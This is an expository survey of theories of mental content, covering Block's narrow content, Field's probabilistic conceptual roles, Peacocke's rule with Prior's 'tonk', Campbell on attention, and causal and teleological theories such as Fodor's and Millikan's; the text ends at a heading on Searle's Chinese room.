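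Fodor could reply that a hypothesis about how "force" works must also be in terms the student already has. This is true, but those terms need only describe words, numbers and problems, and none of them has to mean force. It is harder to explain how she gets from describing a role to having a symbol that plays it. A person can know the rules for using a word in a foreign physics textbook without thinking in that word. Block says that the word, or a new Mentalese symbol linked to it, comes to have the right function in her brain. If so, some of the learning is acquiring a habit, and Fodor's first step is also incomplete. Block adds that his theory shows only that people *needn't* learn words through definitions; psychologists would have to find out whether they do.

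### The case for narrow content

Block's case for an inner component depends on what different people's thoughts have in common. If two pedestrians each think "I am in danger of being run over", their thoughts have different wide contents because they are about different people. Yet each glances at the traffic and jumps aside, and we would explain both jumps the same way. Similarly, two men who each believe "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion, although their false beliefs are about different people.

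Narrow content also helps to fix reference. Block describes its contribution as a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to referents. The function for "I" maps each thinker to that thinker. The function for "water" maps Earth to H2O and Twin Earth to XYZ. A context can't just be a location, because Harman's traveller still thinks about H2O when she lands on Twin Earth.

Only a small part of a word's role seems to help fix its reference. Someone who believed that pure water was slightly blue would still refer to water by "water", though she might send back a clear glass of it. So the part of the role that explains people's behaviour includes more than the part that helps fix reference. Block calls the larger part "narrow content" and admits that this is a substantial theoretical commitment.

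Wide content can also help predict behaviour. Suppose people tend to avoid open spaces, however they think of them. If Fred can walk home through Copley Square or along a city street, we can predict that he will take the street. We don't need to know whether he thinks of the square as "Copley Square" or just as "that".

Block argues that explaining behaviour by narrow content need not be circular, even though it seems empty to say that someone jumped because her thought had a certain content if the thought has that content partly because it tends to make people jump. Geneticists once defined genes by their effects, and their explanations weren't empty. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene cause anemia, while one copy gives resistance to malaria, so a biologist who inferred the gene from one effect could use it to predict the other. Biologists later identified genes as pieces of DNA, without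 relying on those effects. Thoughts could be identified in a similar way only if a symbol such as CAT had a physical form in the brain that stayed the same for at least short periods, as Block hopes it does.

In reply to Fodor's charge of a "fallacy of subtraction", Block grants that taking away one aspect of a thing can leave nothing behind: subtracting colour from redness does not leave colourless redness. But he compares narrow content to the fist movement a man makes when he hits someone, which he could also have made in an empty room.

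This comparison partly supports Fodor, since moving a fist in an empty room isn't a kind of hitting. Likewise, the inner role could be necessary for content without being about anything. Block can accept this, since he cares little about the label. But he thinks it would be a mistake to exclude narrow content from semantics because it differs from what people ordinarily call meaning. Physicists did not stop counting electrons as matter when they found that electrons aren't solid and diffract like light. Block would have a more serious problem if nobody could say when two symbols have the same inner role.

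### Field's definition

Hartry Field's 1977 paper gives an exact answer for the symbols of a single thinker. As Edwards (1991), in *Extensionalist Semantics after Quine*, explains it, Field assumes that a person has a language of thought and implicitly assigns probabilities to its sentences. The expression P(A given C) stands for how confident she is in A on the supposition that C is true. Field's definition is then:

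A and B have the same conceptual role for a person = for every sentence C in her inner language, P(A given C) = P(B given C)

Suppose Mara calls a bright object in the evening sky "Hesperus" and a bright object in the morning sky "Phosphorus". Both are the planet Venus, but she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that they are the same planet. She has no idea whether either has mountains, and she thinks that if they are two planets, facts about one are no evidence about the other.

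If there is one planet, the two names must go together, which gives 0.1 to mountains on both and 0.1 to mountains on neither. If there are two planets, the remaining 0.8 divides equally among four possibilities. Her probabilities are therefore:

| | Phosphorus has mountains | Phosphorus has no mountains |
|---|---|---|
| **Hesperus has mountains** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Hesperus has no mountains** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

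Let A be "Hesperus has mountains" and B be "Phosphorus has mountains". Mara gives each a probability of 0.5, and gives a probability of 0.3 to both being true. If C is A itself, then P(A given C) is 1, but P(B given C) is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. So A and B have different roles for Mara, even though both are about Venus and both are true if Venus has mountains.

Field assigns probabilities to sentences, which matters here. On a view that David Chalmers calls referentialism in *Probability and Propositions*, someone who believes A believes the same proposition as someone who believes B. If Mara's probabilities belonged to such propositions, one proposition would have a probability of both 1 and 0.6 on the same supposition.

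Now suppose Mara becomes certain that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The table then has 0.5 in two cells and 0 in the others, and P(B given A) rises to 1. A and B now have the same probability given any C that she thinks has some chance of being true. This follows from the textbook formula, on which P(A given C) is the probability of A and C together divided by the probability of C. With this formula, two sentences have the same role for a person whenever she is certain that they are either both true or both false.

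That would be a bad result, because most people are certain that snow is white and that grass is green. Edwards says that Field can still distinguish the two sentences. Let C be the claim that below freezing all objects take on a bluish tinge for which the human eye compensates. Given C, a person would be less confident that snow is white but just as confident that grass is green. But this works only if Field treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the textbook formula. Under that formula, someone completely certain that snow is white remains certain given any claim to which she assigns a probability above zero, and the conditional probability is undefined if she assigns the claim zero. Basic conditional probabilities can have values even for suppositions she has ruled out. Mara's two names can then still differ in role, because she can suppose that she was wrong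 about there being one planet.

### Comparing two people

We cannot use Field's definition to determine whether A plays the same role for Mara as for someone else. Suppose Tom is an astronomer who has always known that Hesperus is Phosphorus. To compare P(A given C) for Mara and Tom, for every C, we would need to know which of Tom's inner sentences corresponds to each of Mara's, and that is something we wanted a theory of content to explain. Even if we knew, the probabilities would differ. P(B given A) was 0.6 for Mara before her discovery and is 1 for Tom. Almost any difference in what two people know will make some of their conditional probabilities differ.

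Block reports that, for this reason, Field doubted that we can compare roles between people and so put great weight on reference. In a 1984 talk, Field suggested doing without meaning and content altogether. Block has to take these doubts seriously, because the case for narrow content relied on what different people have in common. Exact duplicates like the Oscars pose no difficulty, since all their numbers would match, but the numbers could differ between two ordinary pedestrians who jump out of the way. Block replies by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, which raises problems of its own.

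Field's outer component combines a theory of truth with a causal theory of reference. Edwards's example is the German sentence "Beethoven wohnte in Deutschland". Saying that it is true if and only if Beethoven lived in Germany would only translate the sentence. For Field, it is true if and only if "Beethoven" stands for some x, "Deutschland" stands for some y, "wohnte in" stands for some relation, and x has that relation to y. The causal theory explains what makes a word stand for something.

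Field thinks we need truth and reference because we learn about the world from other people's beliefs. If a neighbour who usually knows about the roads believes that the bridge is closed, you can take another route without checking. You are relying on her beliefs about roads tending to be true. The inner role of her belief might explain why she avoids the bridge, but you can't learn from that role alone that the bridge is closed.

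### Objections to the probabilities

Harman objects that Field's probabilities give at best a theory of which thoughts support or cohere with one another, not a theory of inference, which normally involves changing one's mind. Block replies that, for those who analyse reasoning in terms of probabilities, lowering one's degree of belief in a claim from 0.67 to 0.52 is changing one's mind. Harman can reject this analysis, but he needs an argument against it.

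Harman also uses his point about the exponential growth of probabilities against Field. According to Block, Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require a billion probabilities. That is the worst case, and someone who treated all thirty as independent would need only thirty. But most of what people believe is not independent, so the objection still makes it unlikely that Field's definition describes what goes on in anyone's head.

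Field could answer that the probabilities describe how people ought to reason. Dietz, who takes Field's paper as a guide, treats conceptual roles as constraints on *reasonable* degrees of belief, and a standard constraint is that logical truths get the highest degree. Block leaves open whether conceptual roles are ideal or actual, and he sees a difficulty either way for any theory of them. Ideal roles may be far removed from what people actually do, but actual roles may have to include common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds.

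Block's own objection is that Field's account leaves out the reasoning that leads people to new hypotheses, which Block counts as part of conceptual role. A detective who suspects the butler and the cook can shift her probabilities between them as the evidence comes in. If it turns out that neither could have done it, she may think for the first time of the gardener. She can use the rules of probability to revise her confidence in the hypotheses she has, but not to come up with new ones. Block also points out that Field's roles are not quite causal, though Field evidently had in mind the effects of new evidence on what people believe.

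### A framework that needs thoughts with parts

Block's version depends on the empirical assumption that thoughts have parts which can recombine. He supports it with the number of thoughts people can have. There are more than 10^47 sentences of the form "n times m equals q" where n and m have twelve digits and q has twenty-four, while fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Many of these sentences are too absurd to believe, such as the claim that nine hundred billion times itself is zero (written as twenty-four zeros), but anyone who understands arithmetic can think them. Block does not see how a brain could be ready to think any one of them unless it could build them out of parts.

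Block's theory in this form requires thoughts to have recombinable parts. If they don't, he says he would look for another version of functionalism about meaning. He doesn't claim that there are literally sentences in the brain or that all reasoning manipulates symbols. A computer, for example, may multiply by breaking a problem into additions, then add with a circuit that contains no symbols for the steps. Like Fodor, Block allows that a rule can govern reasoning without being stored as a sentence.

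Block calls the theory "more of a framework for a theory than a theory" and says he is far from a true believer. He compares it to the causal theory of reference. Philosophers disagree about every detailed version of that theory, but it seems clear that causal chains help explain how someone can refer to Napoleon while being wrong about most of what he did. Block thinks conceptual roles must have some similar place in a complete account of meaning. He is willing to settle for a theory of human meaning, which would not explain what it takes for other kinds of thinker to mean something. He considers what makes two conceptual roles the same to be the crucial question for the framework, and he does not claim to have answered it.

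## Do functional roles settle truth conditions? Block, Campbell and Peacocke

Harman held that a concept's role fixes what the concept refers to, and therefore what would make thoughts containing it true. Block held that the role does this only with the help of a separate relation of reference. In 1986 Block suggested that this disagreement might be only verbal, and he returned to the point in "Functional Role and Truth Conditions", a symposium paper published by the Aristotelian Society (1987). He later summarized the paper as arguing that one-factor and two-factor theories do not differ in substance.

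### Cutting a role off at the skin

Block's argument begins with what Harman has to add to his theory to get reference right. Harman appeals to a normal context to explain why the traveller on Twin Earth still thinks about H2O, and to the minds of experts to explain how a novice can refer to elms. Block adds a case about the past, in which a woman overhears two strangers talking about Aristotle and misunderstands most of what they say. She can now think about Aristotle, though most of her beliefs about him are false. Harman would presumably have to extend the role of her concept through the strangers, and through the people they learned the name from, all the way back to Aristotle, which is the same kind of chain that a causal theory of reference describes.

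The part of a Harman long-arm role that lies inside the skin is one of Block's short-arm roles. If the part outside is just a familiar theory of reference, then Harman has the same two components as Block and merely counts them as one. Block thinks it is up to Harman to show that the outer part is something else.

An objection from Fodor shows how closely the two theories match. He asked how a theory based on roles could allow a sighted person and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, to mean the same thing by "Water tastes great". Nothing she believed about water rested on sight or hearing. Block answers that they mean the same because their concepts are of the same stuff, and that either theory can say so. He would put this fact in the reference component, and Harman in the outer part of the role.

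Loar complained instead that Harman's appeals to the normal context and to experts were ad hoc, which suggests that Harman added them to get the right answers and not because the idea of a role required them. This may be true, but it is hardly a reason to prefer a two-factor theory, because a causal theory of reference also has to explain why the traveller's word "water" is not about the liquid causing her to use it.

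Harman could reply that being able to divide something in two does not show that it has two ingredients. Someone can record one side of a telephone call, but whether "Yes, that's fine" accepts an offer or forgives an insult depends on what the other person said. Harman thought that, similarly, we can't specify most inner roles without mentioning things outside the body. If he is right, the part of a role inside the body still includes many facts about the brain, but it may not include anything that belongs in a theory of meaning.

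So Block and Harman can still disagree about whether the inner half is a useful unit for psychology. Block needs it to explain why two men with burning trousers both jump into their pools, while Harman is not committed to any separable narrow aspect of meaning. The disagreement is substantive, since psychologists might find that inner roles support good explanations or that they don't. But it isn't about truth conditions, because the two theories can agree in every case about which thoughts are true, and of what.

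Block's theory and Harman's can agree only if reference is itself a matter of causes and effects. Joining Block's short-arm role to whatever relation connects the thinker with the object gives the longer causal role in Harman's theory. If that relation were not a causal role, the combination would not be one either, and the theories would really differ.

### Moses the fig merchant

Even if the two theories are equivalent, one component might explain the other. Block thinks the conceptual role comes first. On his view, it determines what *kind* of relation reference is, though not which thing a word refers to.

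His example is a story of Kripke's. Suppose that Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did. He was an Egyptian who travelled around selling figs, and he spread the stories about the bulrushes and the burning bush himself. There are two ways to react to this:

- "In that case, Moses didn't do the things the Bible says he did."
- "In that case, there was never any such person as Moses."

Kripke expects us to react in the first way, and most people who hear the story do. This suggests that we use "Moses" for the man at the other end of the right causal chain, even if he doesn't fit the descriptions we associate with the name. According to a rival theory, a name refers to whoever fits enough of those descriptions. If that were true, we would have reacted in the second way.

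Block points out that we can discover which theory of names is right just by considering what we would say about imaginary cases. What we would say is a fact about how names work in our thinking, and so about their conceptual role. He concludes that if the causal theory is true of names, their conceptual role makes it true.

We can imagine a second community whose name "Moses" goes back to the same fig merchant through the same kind of causal chain, but whose members would all react in the second way. If Kripke's story is true, our name refers to the merchant and theirs refers to nobody. Since both communities have the same kind of chain, it can't fully explain why our name refers to him.

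Twin Earth shows that a term's functional role does not pick out a referent by itself. The role of "water" in effect specifies the liquid that stands in the right causal relation to the speaker, and the speaker's surroundings determine which liquid that is.

Block admits that people's actual reactions are an imperfect guide. When some philosophers first proposed that mental states are brain states, others felt there was something wrong with the meaning of "I just drank a glass of H2O". Block suspects they were only reacting to the oddity of mixing a scientific term with everyday words. This caution is sensible, but he then needs some way to tell which reactions reflect how a word works and which come from something else. He can't appeal to what the word refers to, because the reactions were supposed to explain that.

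### What joins the two components

Fodor and Ernest LePore raised a related difficulty in 1992. If meaning has two components, a theory of meaning has to explain how they are connected. Block reports their example of a sentence that people reason with exactly as they do with "water is greenish", although what makes it true is that 3 is prime. The challenge is to say why there couldn't be such a sentence. A person with it in her head would infer that the stuff in her glass is greenish, but the sentence's truth would depend only on arithmetic.

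Block replies that nothing in conceptual role semantics specifies which roles can go with which truth conditions. Anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions can ask how they are related, whether or not they regard the two as components of meaning, so the question isn't a special problem for him.

He is right that everyone can ask the question, but a two-factor theorist has more reason to want an answer. Block says that the two components together make up a sentence's meaning. If any role could go with any truth condition, a meaning would be just a pair of unrelated facts, and it would be puzzling that people's inferences so often lead from one truth to another.

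Block's discussion of Moses offers a better answer than this reply. If the role of "water" determines that the word refers to whatever liquid has the right causal relation to its users, then "water is greenish" can be about different liquids in different surroundings, but never about the number 3. The role rules out most candidate truth conditions, though it does not fix a single one. Whether this works for words in general depends on whether some rule leads from roles to truth conditions.

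### Loar's claim and Ramsey's chicken

Appiah (2011), in *Truth conditions*, quotes a 1980 remark by Brian Loar. Loar grants that, in a sense, we can specify what beliefs do without mentioning truth conditions, but he says that "those functional roles determine the belief's truth conditions".

A description that leaves out truth conditions could still settle them. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher and mathematician Loar was writing about, gave a simple example in 1927. A chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences with them. The experiences produce an inner state that makes the chicken avoid the caterpillars, and we can describe that state entirely by these causes and effects. But avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey proposed to treat the condition under which the behaviour is useful as the condition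 under which the belief is true.

The example shows how Loar's claim could be correct, though it is too simple. Avoiding harmless caterpillars would also be useful if a hawk were watching the plants they live on, but that doesn't make the chicken's belief a belief about hawks. To exclude such readings, we would have to look at how the state combines with others, such as the chicken's beliefs about where it is safe to feed.

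Loar's claim is false if he means short-arm roles, because the two Oscars in the Twin Earth case have beliefs about "water" with the same short-arm roles but different truth conditions. It can still be true of long-arm roles, or of short-arm roles together with a thinker's surroundings. Block counts a 1982 paper by Loar as a version of the two-factor theory.

### Peacocke's rule

In a 1992 book, Christopher Peacocke, an English philosopher of mind, proposed a general rule for getting from roles to reference. His account of a concept has two parts. A *possession condition* states what a thinker must be disposed to do to have the concept. A *determination theory* states how the possession condition and the world together fix what the concept refers to. Roughly, the concept refers to whatever makes the basic inferences in the possession condition correct, in the sense that they never lead from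 truths to a falsehood.

Conjunction is the clearest example. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find three kinds of step "primitively compelling", which means that they strike her as compelling without resting on any further argument. They are the steps that Harman used for the symbol #: from P and Q to P # Q, and from P # Q to P and to Q. We want to know which truth conditions for P # Q would make all three steps correct. There are four cases to consider:

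| P | Q | What the steps require of P # Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | It must be true, or the step from P and Q would lead to a falsehood. |
| true | false | It must be false, or the step to Q would lead to a falsehood. |
| false | true | It must be false, or the step to P would lead to a falsehood. |
| false | false | It must be false, for both of the last two reasons. |

A truth table with four rows can be filled in sixteen ways, and only the usual table for "and" makes all three steps correct. So we can get from a thinker's dispositions to a truth condition. But "and" is an unusually neat case. Rudolf Carnap showed in the 1940s that the usual rules for "or" and "not" do not fully determine their truth tables.

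Peacocke's rule also answers Fodor and LePore. Suppose that "water is greenish" were true if and only if 3 is prime. Since 3 is prime whatever water is like, the sentence would be true even if all water were perfectly clear. Someone who inferred from it that the water in her glass is greenish would then be inferring a falsehood from a truth. On Peacocke's account, a sentence's role determines its truth condition, and this truth condition is the wrong one for the role because it makes obvious inferences incorrect.

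We still need a reason to accept the rule that the right truth conditions are the ones that make a thinker's inferences correct. We could have assigned # a table that made every one of her steps a mistake, without changing any of the causes and effects. We can find a possible reason in Ramsey's example of the chicken. People act on what they infer, and they mostly succeed when their beliefs are true, so truth conditions that made their basic inferences go wrong would leave their successes unexplained. If this is the reason, the rule relies on how well thinkers' actions succeed as well as on their inferences.

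The rule also depends on a list of basic inferences. If every inference a person was inclined to make counted as basic, the list would include her mistakes, and usually nothing would make every inference on it correct.

### A connective that nothing could mean

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, published a joke in 1960 that has become the standard test for theories like these. He was attacking the idea that rules of inference are enough to give a word a meaning. If they were, he said, we could introduce a new connective, "tonk", with two rules:

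- From P, infer "P tonk Q".
- From "P tonk Q", infer Q.

The first rule resembles one for "or", since "the cat is in or the dog is in" follows from "the cat is in". The second resembles one for "and". Together, the two rules let anyone infer any claim from any other in two steps. From "Paris is in France", we can infer "Paris is in France tonk the moon is made of cheese" by the first rule, and then "the moon is made of cheese" by the second.

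Using Peacocke's method on "tonk" shows exactly where the trouble is:

| P | Q | What the rules require of "P tonk Q" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | It must be true, by the first rule. |
| true | false | It must be true, by the first rule, and false, by the second. |
| false | true | Neither rule requires anything. |
| false | false | It must be false, by the second rule. |

The second row can't be filled in. When P is true and Q is false, the first rule leads to a falsehood unless "P tonk Q" is true, and the second leads to a falsehood unless it is false. Giving "tonk" a more complicated meaning than a truth table wouldn't help, because any truth condition for "P tonk Q" would have to both hold and fail to hold whenever P was true and Q was false. No condition can do this, so "tonk" has no reference, and Peacocke can say that there is no such concept.

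This helps fill a gap in Block's theory, which has no general account of what makes a role "appropriate" for a meaningful word. A programmer could easily give "tonk" a role by taking the system in which an inner arrow means "if ... then" and adding instructions to write "P tonk Q" whenever P is present and Q whenever "P tonk Q" is present. We could describe this role by the shapes of the symbols, just as Block does for the arrow, and the system would soon write down every sentence it could form. So a clearly described inferential role is not enough to make a symbol meaningful. Peacocke also requires that something make the role's basic inferences correct.

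A defender of roles can deal with "tonk" without appealing to truth. Harman might say that no word could have its full role in anyone's thinking, since a person disposed to infer everything from anything would have no stable beliefs. The logician Nuel Belnap answered Prior in 1962 by proposing that we may add a new logical word only if it doesn't let us draw new inferences between claims that don't contain it. "Tonk" fails this test because it lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese from a claim about Paris, and neither claim contains the word.

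Belnap's restriction works well for logic but would be too strict for most other concepts. Much of the point of learning the word "force" is that students can then predict where a cart will be in ten seconds. They could already state that the cart would be at a given place, but they couldn't work out whether it would. Peacocke's requirement allows such words, because something in the world can make the new inferences correct.

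Words from failed theories are a harder case for Peacocke's view. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning substance gives off phlogiston, and they drew many conclusions from this. Nothing makes those inferences correct. Yet "phlogiston" was not gibberish. Block mentions that scientists today can't understand the theory without learning something of how its old vocabulary worked, which implies that there was something to understand. Peacocke could reply that "phlogiston" and "tonk" fail to refer for different reasons. Burning things could have given off a substance that made the chemists' inferences correct, whereas nothing could have made the inferences with "tonk" correct. This seems to be the right distinction, but it means that a word needs a possible referent, rather than an actual one, to be meaningful.

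### Attending to a mountain

Block and Peacocke both start with what a thinker does with a concept and then ask what it refers to. John Campbell proposes the opposite order in *Sense and Consciousness* (1998). The paper appeared in a collection on Michael Dummett, who doubted that understanding a sentence could consist in knowing a truth condition that might hold without anyone being able to tell.

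Campbell describes a classical view on which understanding a proposition *is* knowing its truth condition, not just knowing how to check the proposition or what follows from it. On this view, that knowledge must also cause a person to use her particular methods for checking the proposition and drawing conclusions from it, and must justify those methods.

Suppose a walker looks across a valley and thinks, "That mountain has snow on it." To check, she keeps her eyes on the mountain and raises her binoculars. She concludes that she will need spikes on her boots to climb it. A conceptual role theorist would count these steps as part of what gives her thought its content. Campbell thinks they are explained by something more basic, her conscious attention to the mountain. In his view, this attention causes her to check in the way she does. It also justifies her in doing so, because looking harder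 at what she is attending to is a way of finding out about it. Campbell concludes that her grasp of "that mountain" consists in her conscious attention to the mountain.

He contrasts this with a tradition going back to John Locke, in which experience matters to understanding only because it helps us verify what we think. In Campbell's account, the walker's experience lets her think about the mountain itself, and ways of verifying her thoughts come afterwards.

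The proposal could avoid Harman's regress, in which knowing a truth condition always requires understanding a further representation. Campbell calls conscious attention a "pre-intentional acquaintance" with the object, meaning that it comes before any representation with content. If there is such acquaintance, the walker does not need another symbol to know which mountain her thought is about, and the regress doesn't start.

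Campbell's view also survives an argument that Block uses against identifying meaning with truth conditions. Philosophers often represent a sentence's truth condition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Suppose that someone could list all the worlds in a standard order, and a reliable friend told her that a certain sentence is true in exactly the prime-numbered worlds. In a sense she would know its truth condition completely, but she might have no idea that it meant that snow is white. Block prefers Harman's view that people know truth conditions because they understand their words and know how to use the word "true". Campbell can agree that the list of prime numbers is not enough, since it would neither lead anyone to look at some snow nor show why looking was the right thing to do, and he requires knowledge of truth conditions to do both.

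For logical words, the order Campbell describes is less plausible. If a person needed the truth table to justify her step from "P and Q" to P, she would have to reason that "P and Q" is true only when P is true, that it is true, and that P is therefore true. This reasoning already depends on logical steps, and if each needed a similar justification, she could never begin. Peacocke avoids this problem by suggesting that the basic steps are compelling without further argument. The table shows that her steps are correct, but she can take them without consulting it.

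So the order of explanation may differ from concept to concept. Campbell's argument is about perceptual demonstratives such as "that star" and "that mountain". It can't apply directly to "and", or to "Moses", since no one now can look at Moses. Even for demonstratives, a conceptual role theorist can reply that attention selects which information about the scene reaches the walker's reasoning and guides her hands when she lifts the binoculars. If this selection explains her methods, Block can include it in the conceptual role of "that mountain". Campbell would then have to show that the consciousness of her attention does something that the selection of information does not.

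## Theories that put reference or consciousness first

When Campbell's walker looks across the valley, light from the mountain changes something in her brain, and she consciously sees the mountain. Some philosophers think the effect on her brain explains why her thought is about the mountain, and others think her conscious experience does. Both groups agree that she goes on to draw conclusions and act, but they deny that this gives her thought its content.

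### Photographs, smoke and cream

Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper set off the recent work on causal theories, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy if she has an identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, because the photograph looks just as much like Trudy. Causal theorists think that thoughts are about things in roughly this way. On their view, the symbol HORSE in someone's Mentalese means horse because horses cause it to occur.

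Fred Dretske developed this idea in terms of information. Smoke in a forest carries the information that there is a fire, and the rings of a stump carry information about the tree's age. The theory is attractive because this information doesn't depend on anyone noticing or interpreting it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, signs of this kind can't be false. If there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire, whereas someone can think there is a fire when there isn't.

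Fodor used a joke about looking up Napoleon in the New York Public Library to argue for starting with reference. He was criticizing Johnson-Laird, who had concentrated on the procedures people use to check whether a sentence is true. Fodor accused him of confusing using a word with mentioning it, since searching through stored sentences never leads to Napoleon himself. Block answered this with his separate relation of reference, but Harman can say that a long-arm role already includes the chain of speakers and writers that leads back to Napoleon.

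Dretske made a similar point against the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. However fast you turn the crank of an ice cream maker, you won't get ice cream unless you put in cream. Computation is the crank, and the cream is the relation between a system's symbols and the situations outside it. Block replies that his theory includes this relation and adds conceptual role to it. This is a good defence of the two-factor theory, but in making it Block concedes that computation alone is not enough to give words like "Napoleon" their meaning. It may be enough for "and", since nothing outside the head corresponds to it, and a symbol seems to get this meaning entirely from how a thinker uses it.

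Fodor's third argument resembles his Helen Keller example but uses a blind version of himself who shares his concept of water. A role theorist might say the two concepts have the same role if we describe that role abstractly enough. Fodor preferred a simpler explanation, that both concepts are causally connected to water. Block accepts both explanations and agrees that the second probably matters more. But the connection to water can't be the whole concept, because someone could have two symbols connected to the same stuff and not realize it, like the person who doubts that sodium chloride dissolves.

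### A cow at night

According to the simplest causal theory, a symbol means whatever regularly causes it. If a woman sees a cow across a field on a dark night, and this causes her symbol HORSE, we would say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if cows on dark nights cause HORSE, the theory implies that HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night", so her thought is true. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that the theory cannot account for error, because whatever causes a symbol automatically counts as something the symbol is true of.

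Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a claim with "or" in it. We can't solve it by saying that HORSE means whatever it correlates with best, because HORSE correlates better with "horse or night-time cow" than with "horse" alone.

Some causes that involve no error also make trouble for the theory. The woman might think of horses because someone asks her what jockeys ride, or because she has been thinking about cows, but HORSE doesn't mean a question or a thought about cows. Even when she looks straight at a horse, it affects her only through a pattern of light on her retina, and the theory has to explain why HORSE doesn't mean that pattern. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call the task of solving this problem and the disjunction problem together "the hard problem".

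An obvious repair is to count only what causes HORSE in good conditions, such as daylight. Fodor asked why, even if HORSE means horse in daylight, it should still mean horse after dark. It could instead mean "horse or cow" at night, and then a woman who applies HORSE to a horse by day and to a cow by night is right both times.

Dretske suggested that a symbol gets its meaning during a period of learning, when a teacher corrects the learner's mistakes, and that errors become possible only afterwards. Fodor replied that if a cow had turned up on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused the learner's symbol HORSE too. The training therefore fits the meaning "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as it fits "horse". We could rule out the first meaning by saying that the teacher was trying to teach the learner about horses, but that relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts.

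Role theorists have the same problem, as Block admits, since a person's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, such as calling coyotes "dogs". But they can appeal to more facts about the thinker. The woman expects the animal in the field to neigh, and when it moos she stops thinking it is a horse. Her disposition to correct herself is some reason to count her first thought as an error. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the correction right.

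### Why the cow needs the horse

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. The cow causes HORSE only because it looks like the animals that cause HORSE anyway, but the horses would cause HORSE even if no cow ever did. Fodor proposed, roughly, that HORSE means horse if:

1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and the reverse is not true; and
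3. this dependence holds at each moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

If horses lost their power to cause HORSE, the cow would lose its power too. But if the woman bought better glasses and stopped mistaking cows for horses, horses would still cause HORSE. The cow's power depends on the horses' power, and not the reverse, so by this test HORSE means horse, and she was wrong about the cow.

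The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but salivating doesn't mean food. Once the dogs had been trained, the bell's effect on them no longer depended on the food's effect.

Fodor's theory handles stray thoughts well. A question about jockeys can cause HORSE, but presumably only because HORSE is already connected to horses. It is harder to explain why the second condition should be true. HORSE is an event in the brain, and a surgeon with an electrode could presumably cause it whether or not horses could. So some causes of HORSE don't depend on horses, and Fodor needs a reason to set them aside. It would be circular to answer that a cow causes HORSE by being mistaken for a horse and the electrode doesn't, because mistaking a cow for a horse is thinking that it is a horse, and the theory was supposed to explain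 what it is to think that.

A role theorist can describe the difference without mentioning what HORSE means. The cow causes HORSE through a process that responds to size and shape and also leads the woman to expect neighing and to reconsider when she hears a moo. The electrode bypasses this process. But the process is part of HORSE's conceptual role, so defending Fodor's theory this way means giving up his claim that reference comes first.

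### What a signal is for

Teleological theories instead explain what a representation means by what it is for. The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. What it measures depends on its function. A manufacturer gives a thermometer its function, and Ruth Millikan and others hold that natural selection can give functions to brain states.

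The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with rabbits. Suppose some rabbits inherit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the rabbits have more offspring, and eventually all rabbits have the neurons. Rabbits have these neurons today because of what the neurons did when dogs were near, so their function is to signal dogs, and a rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog has made a mistake. In Millikan's version, which *A Study and Explanation of the Teleological Theory of Mental Content* calls "consumer semantics", the signal's content depends on the systems that use it. Here, that is the system that makes the rabbit freeze, which performed its function when a dog was actually near.

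But the neurons fire at anything that looks like a dog, and a rabbit that freezes at everything that looks like a dog survives just as well. Fodor asked why we should say that evolution selected a signal for dogs rather than for dog-like shapes. If the signal is for dog-like shapes, a rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog has made no mistake. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that only real dogs explain why freezing helped, because real dogs eat rabbits. But Nicholas Agar observed that by this reasoning the signal should mean "predator" of a certain sort, because it makes no difference to the rabbit whether the predator is a dog.

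A role theorist can say that there may be no fact about whether the rabbit's signal means "dog" or "predator", because nothing else the rabbit does would distinguish the two. But a person has separate concepts for dogs and predators and uses them differently, applying the first to a sleeping puppy and the second to a shark.

Teleological theories also make content depend on a thinker's ancestry. Block imagines that an exact duplicate of a baby comes into existence by chance and grows up normally. It would talk like everyone else, but natural selection would have given its brain no functions. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a version in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a man. Harman thought it would be arbitrary whether such a duplicate's "water" thoughts were about H2O or XYZ, which is a much milder conclusion than that the duplicate has no thoughts.

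### Concepts that causes cannot separate

Even if these theories can explain HORSE, other concepts need a different explanation. In metals, electrical conductivity and thermal conductivity rise and fall together. Block uses this fact against an earlier theory of Fodor's, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever state of affairs would lead a well-functioning mind in ideal conditions to have the belief. That theory doesn't distinguish the belief that electrical conductivity is rising from the belief that thermal conductivity is rising. An engineer can distinguish them, because she would test electrical conductivity with a battery and thermal conductivity with a flame.

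Numbers are harder still for a causal theory, since the number seven doesn't cause anything. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins considers an adding machine with the wrong labels on its keys. We can call the labels wrong only because each key already stands for some number in the machine. Cummins argues that the keys stand for numbers because the machine adds, which means that under the right interpretation its display always gives the sum of the numbers entered.

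Cummins also thinks that causal theorists have the explanation backwards. Psychologists who treat the mind as a computer use representations to explain how HORSE occurs when a horse is around. The woman's visual system represents edges and shapes, identifies them as belonging to a large animal with a mane, and so produces HORSE. If representation explains why HORSE matches the world, matching the world can't be what makes HORSE a representation. This argument is good for HORSE but weaker for a symbol that a patch of light triggers directly, without any earlier representations to explain the match.

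### Searle in the Chinese room

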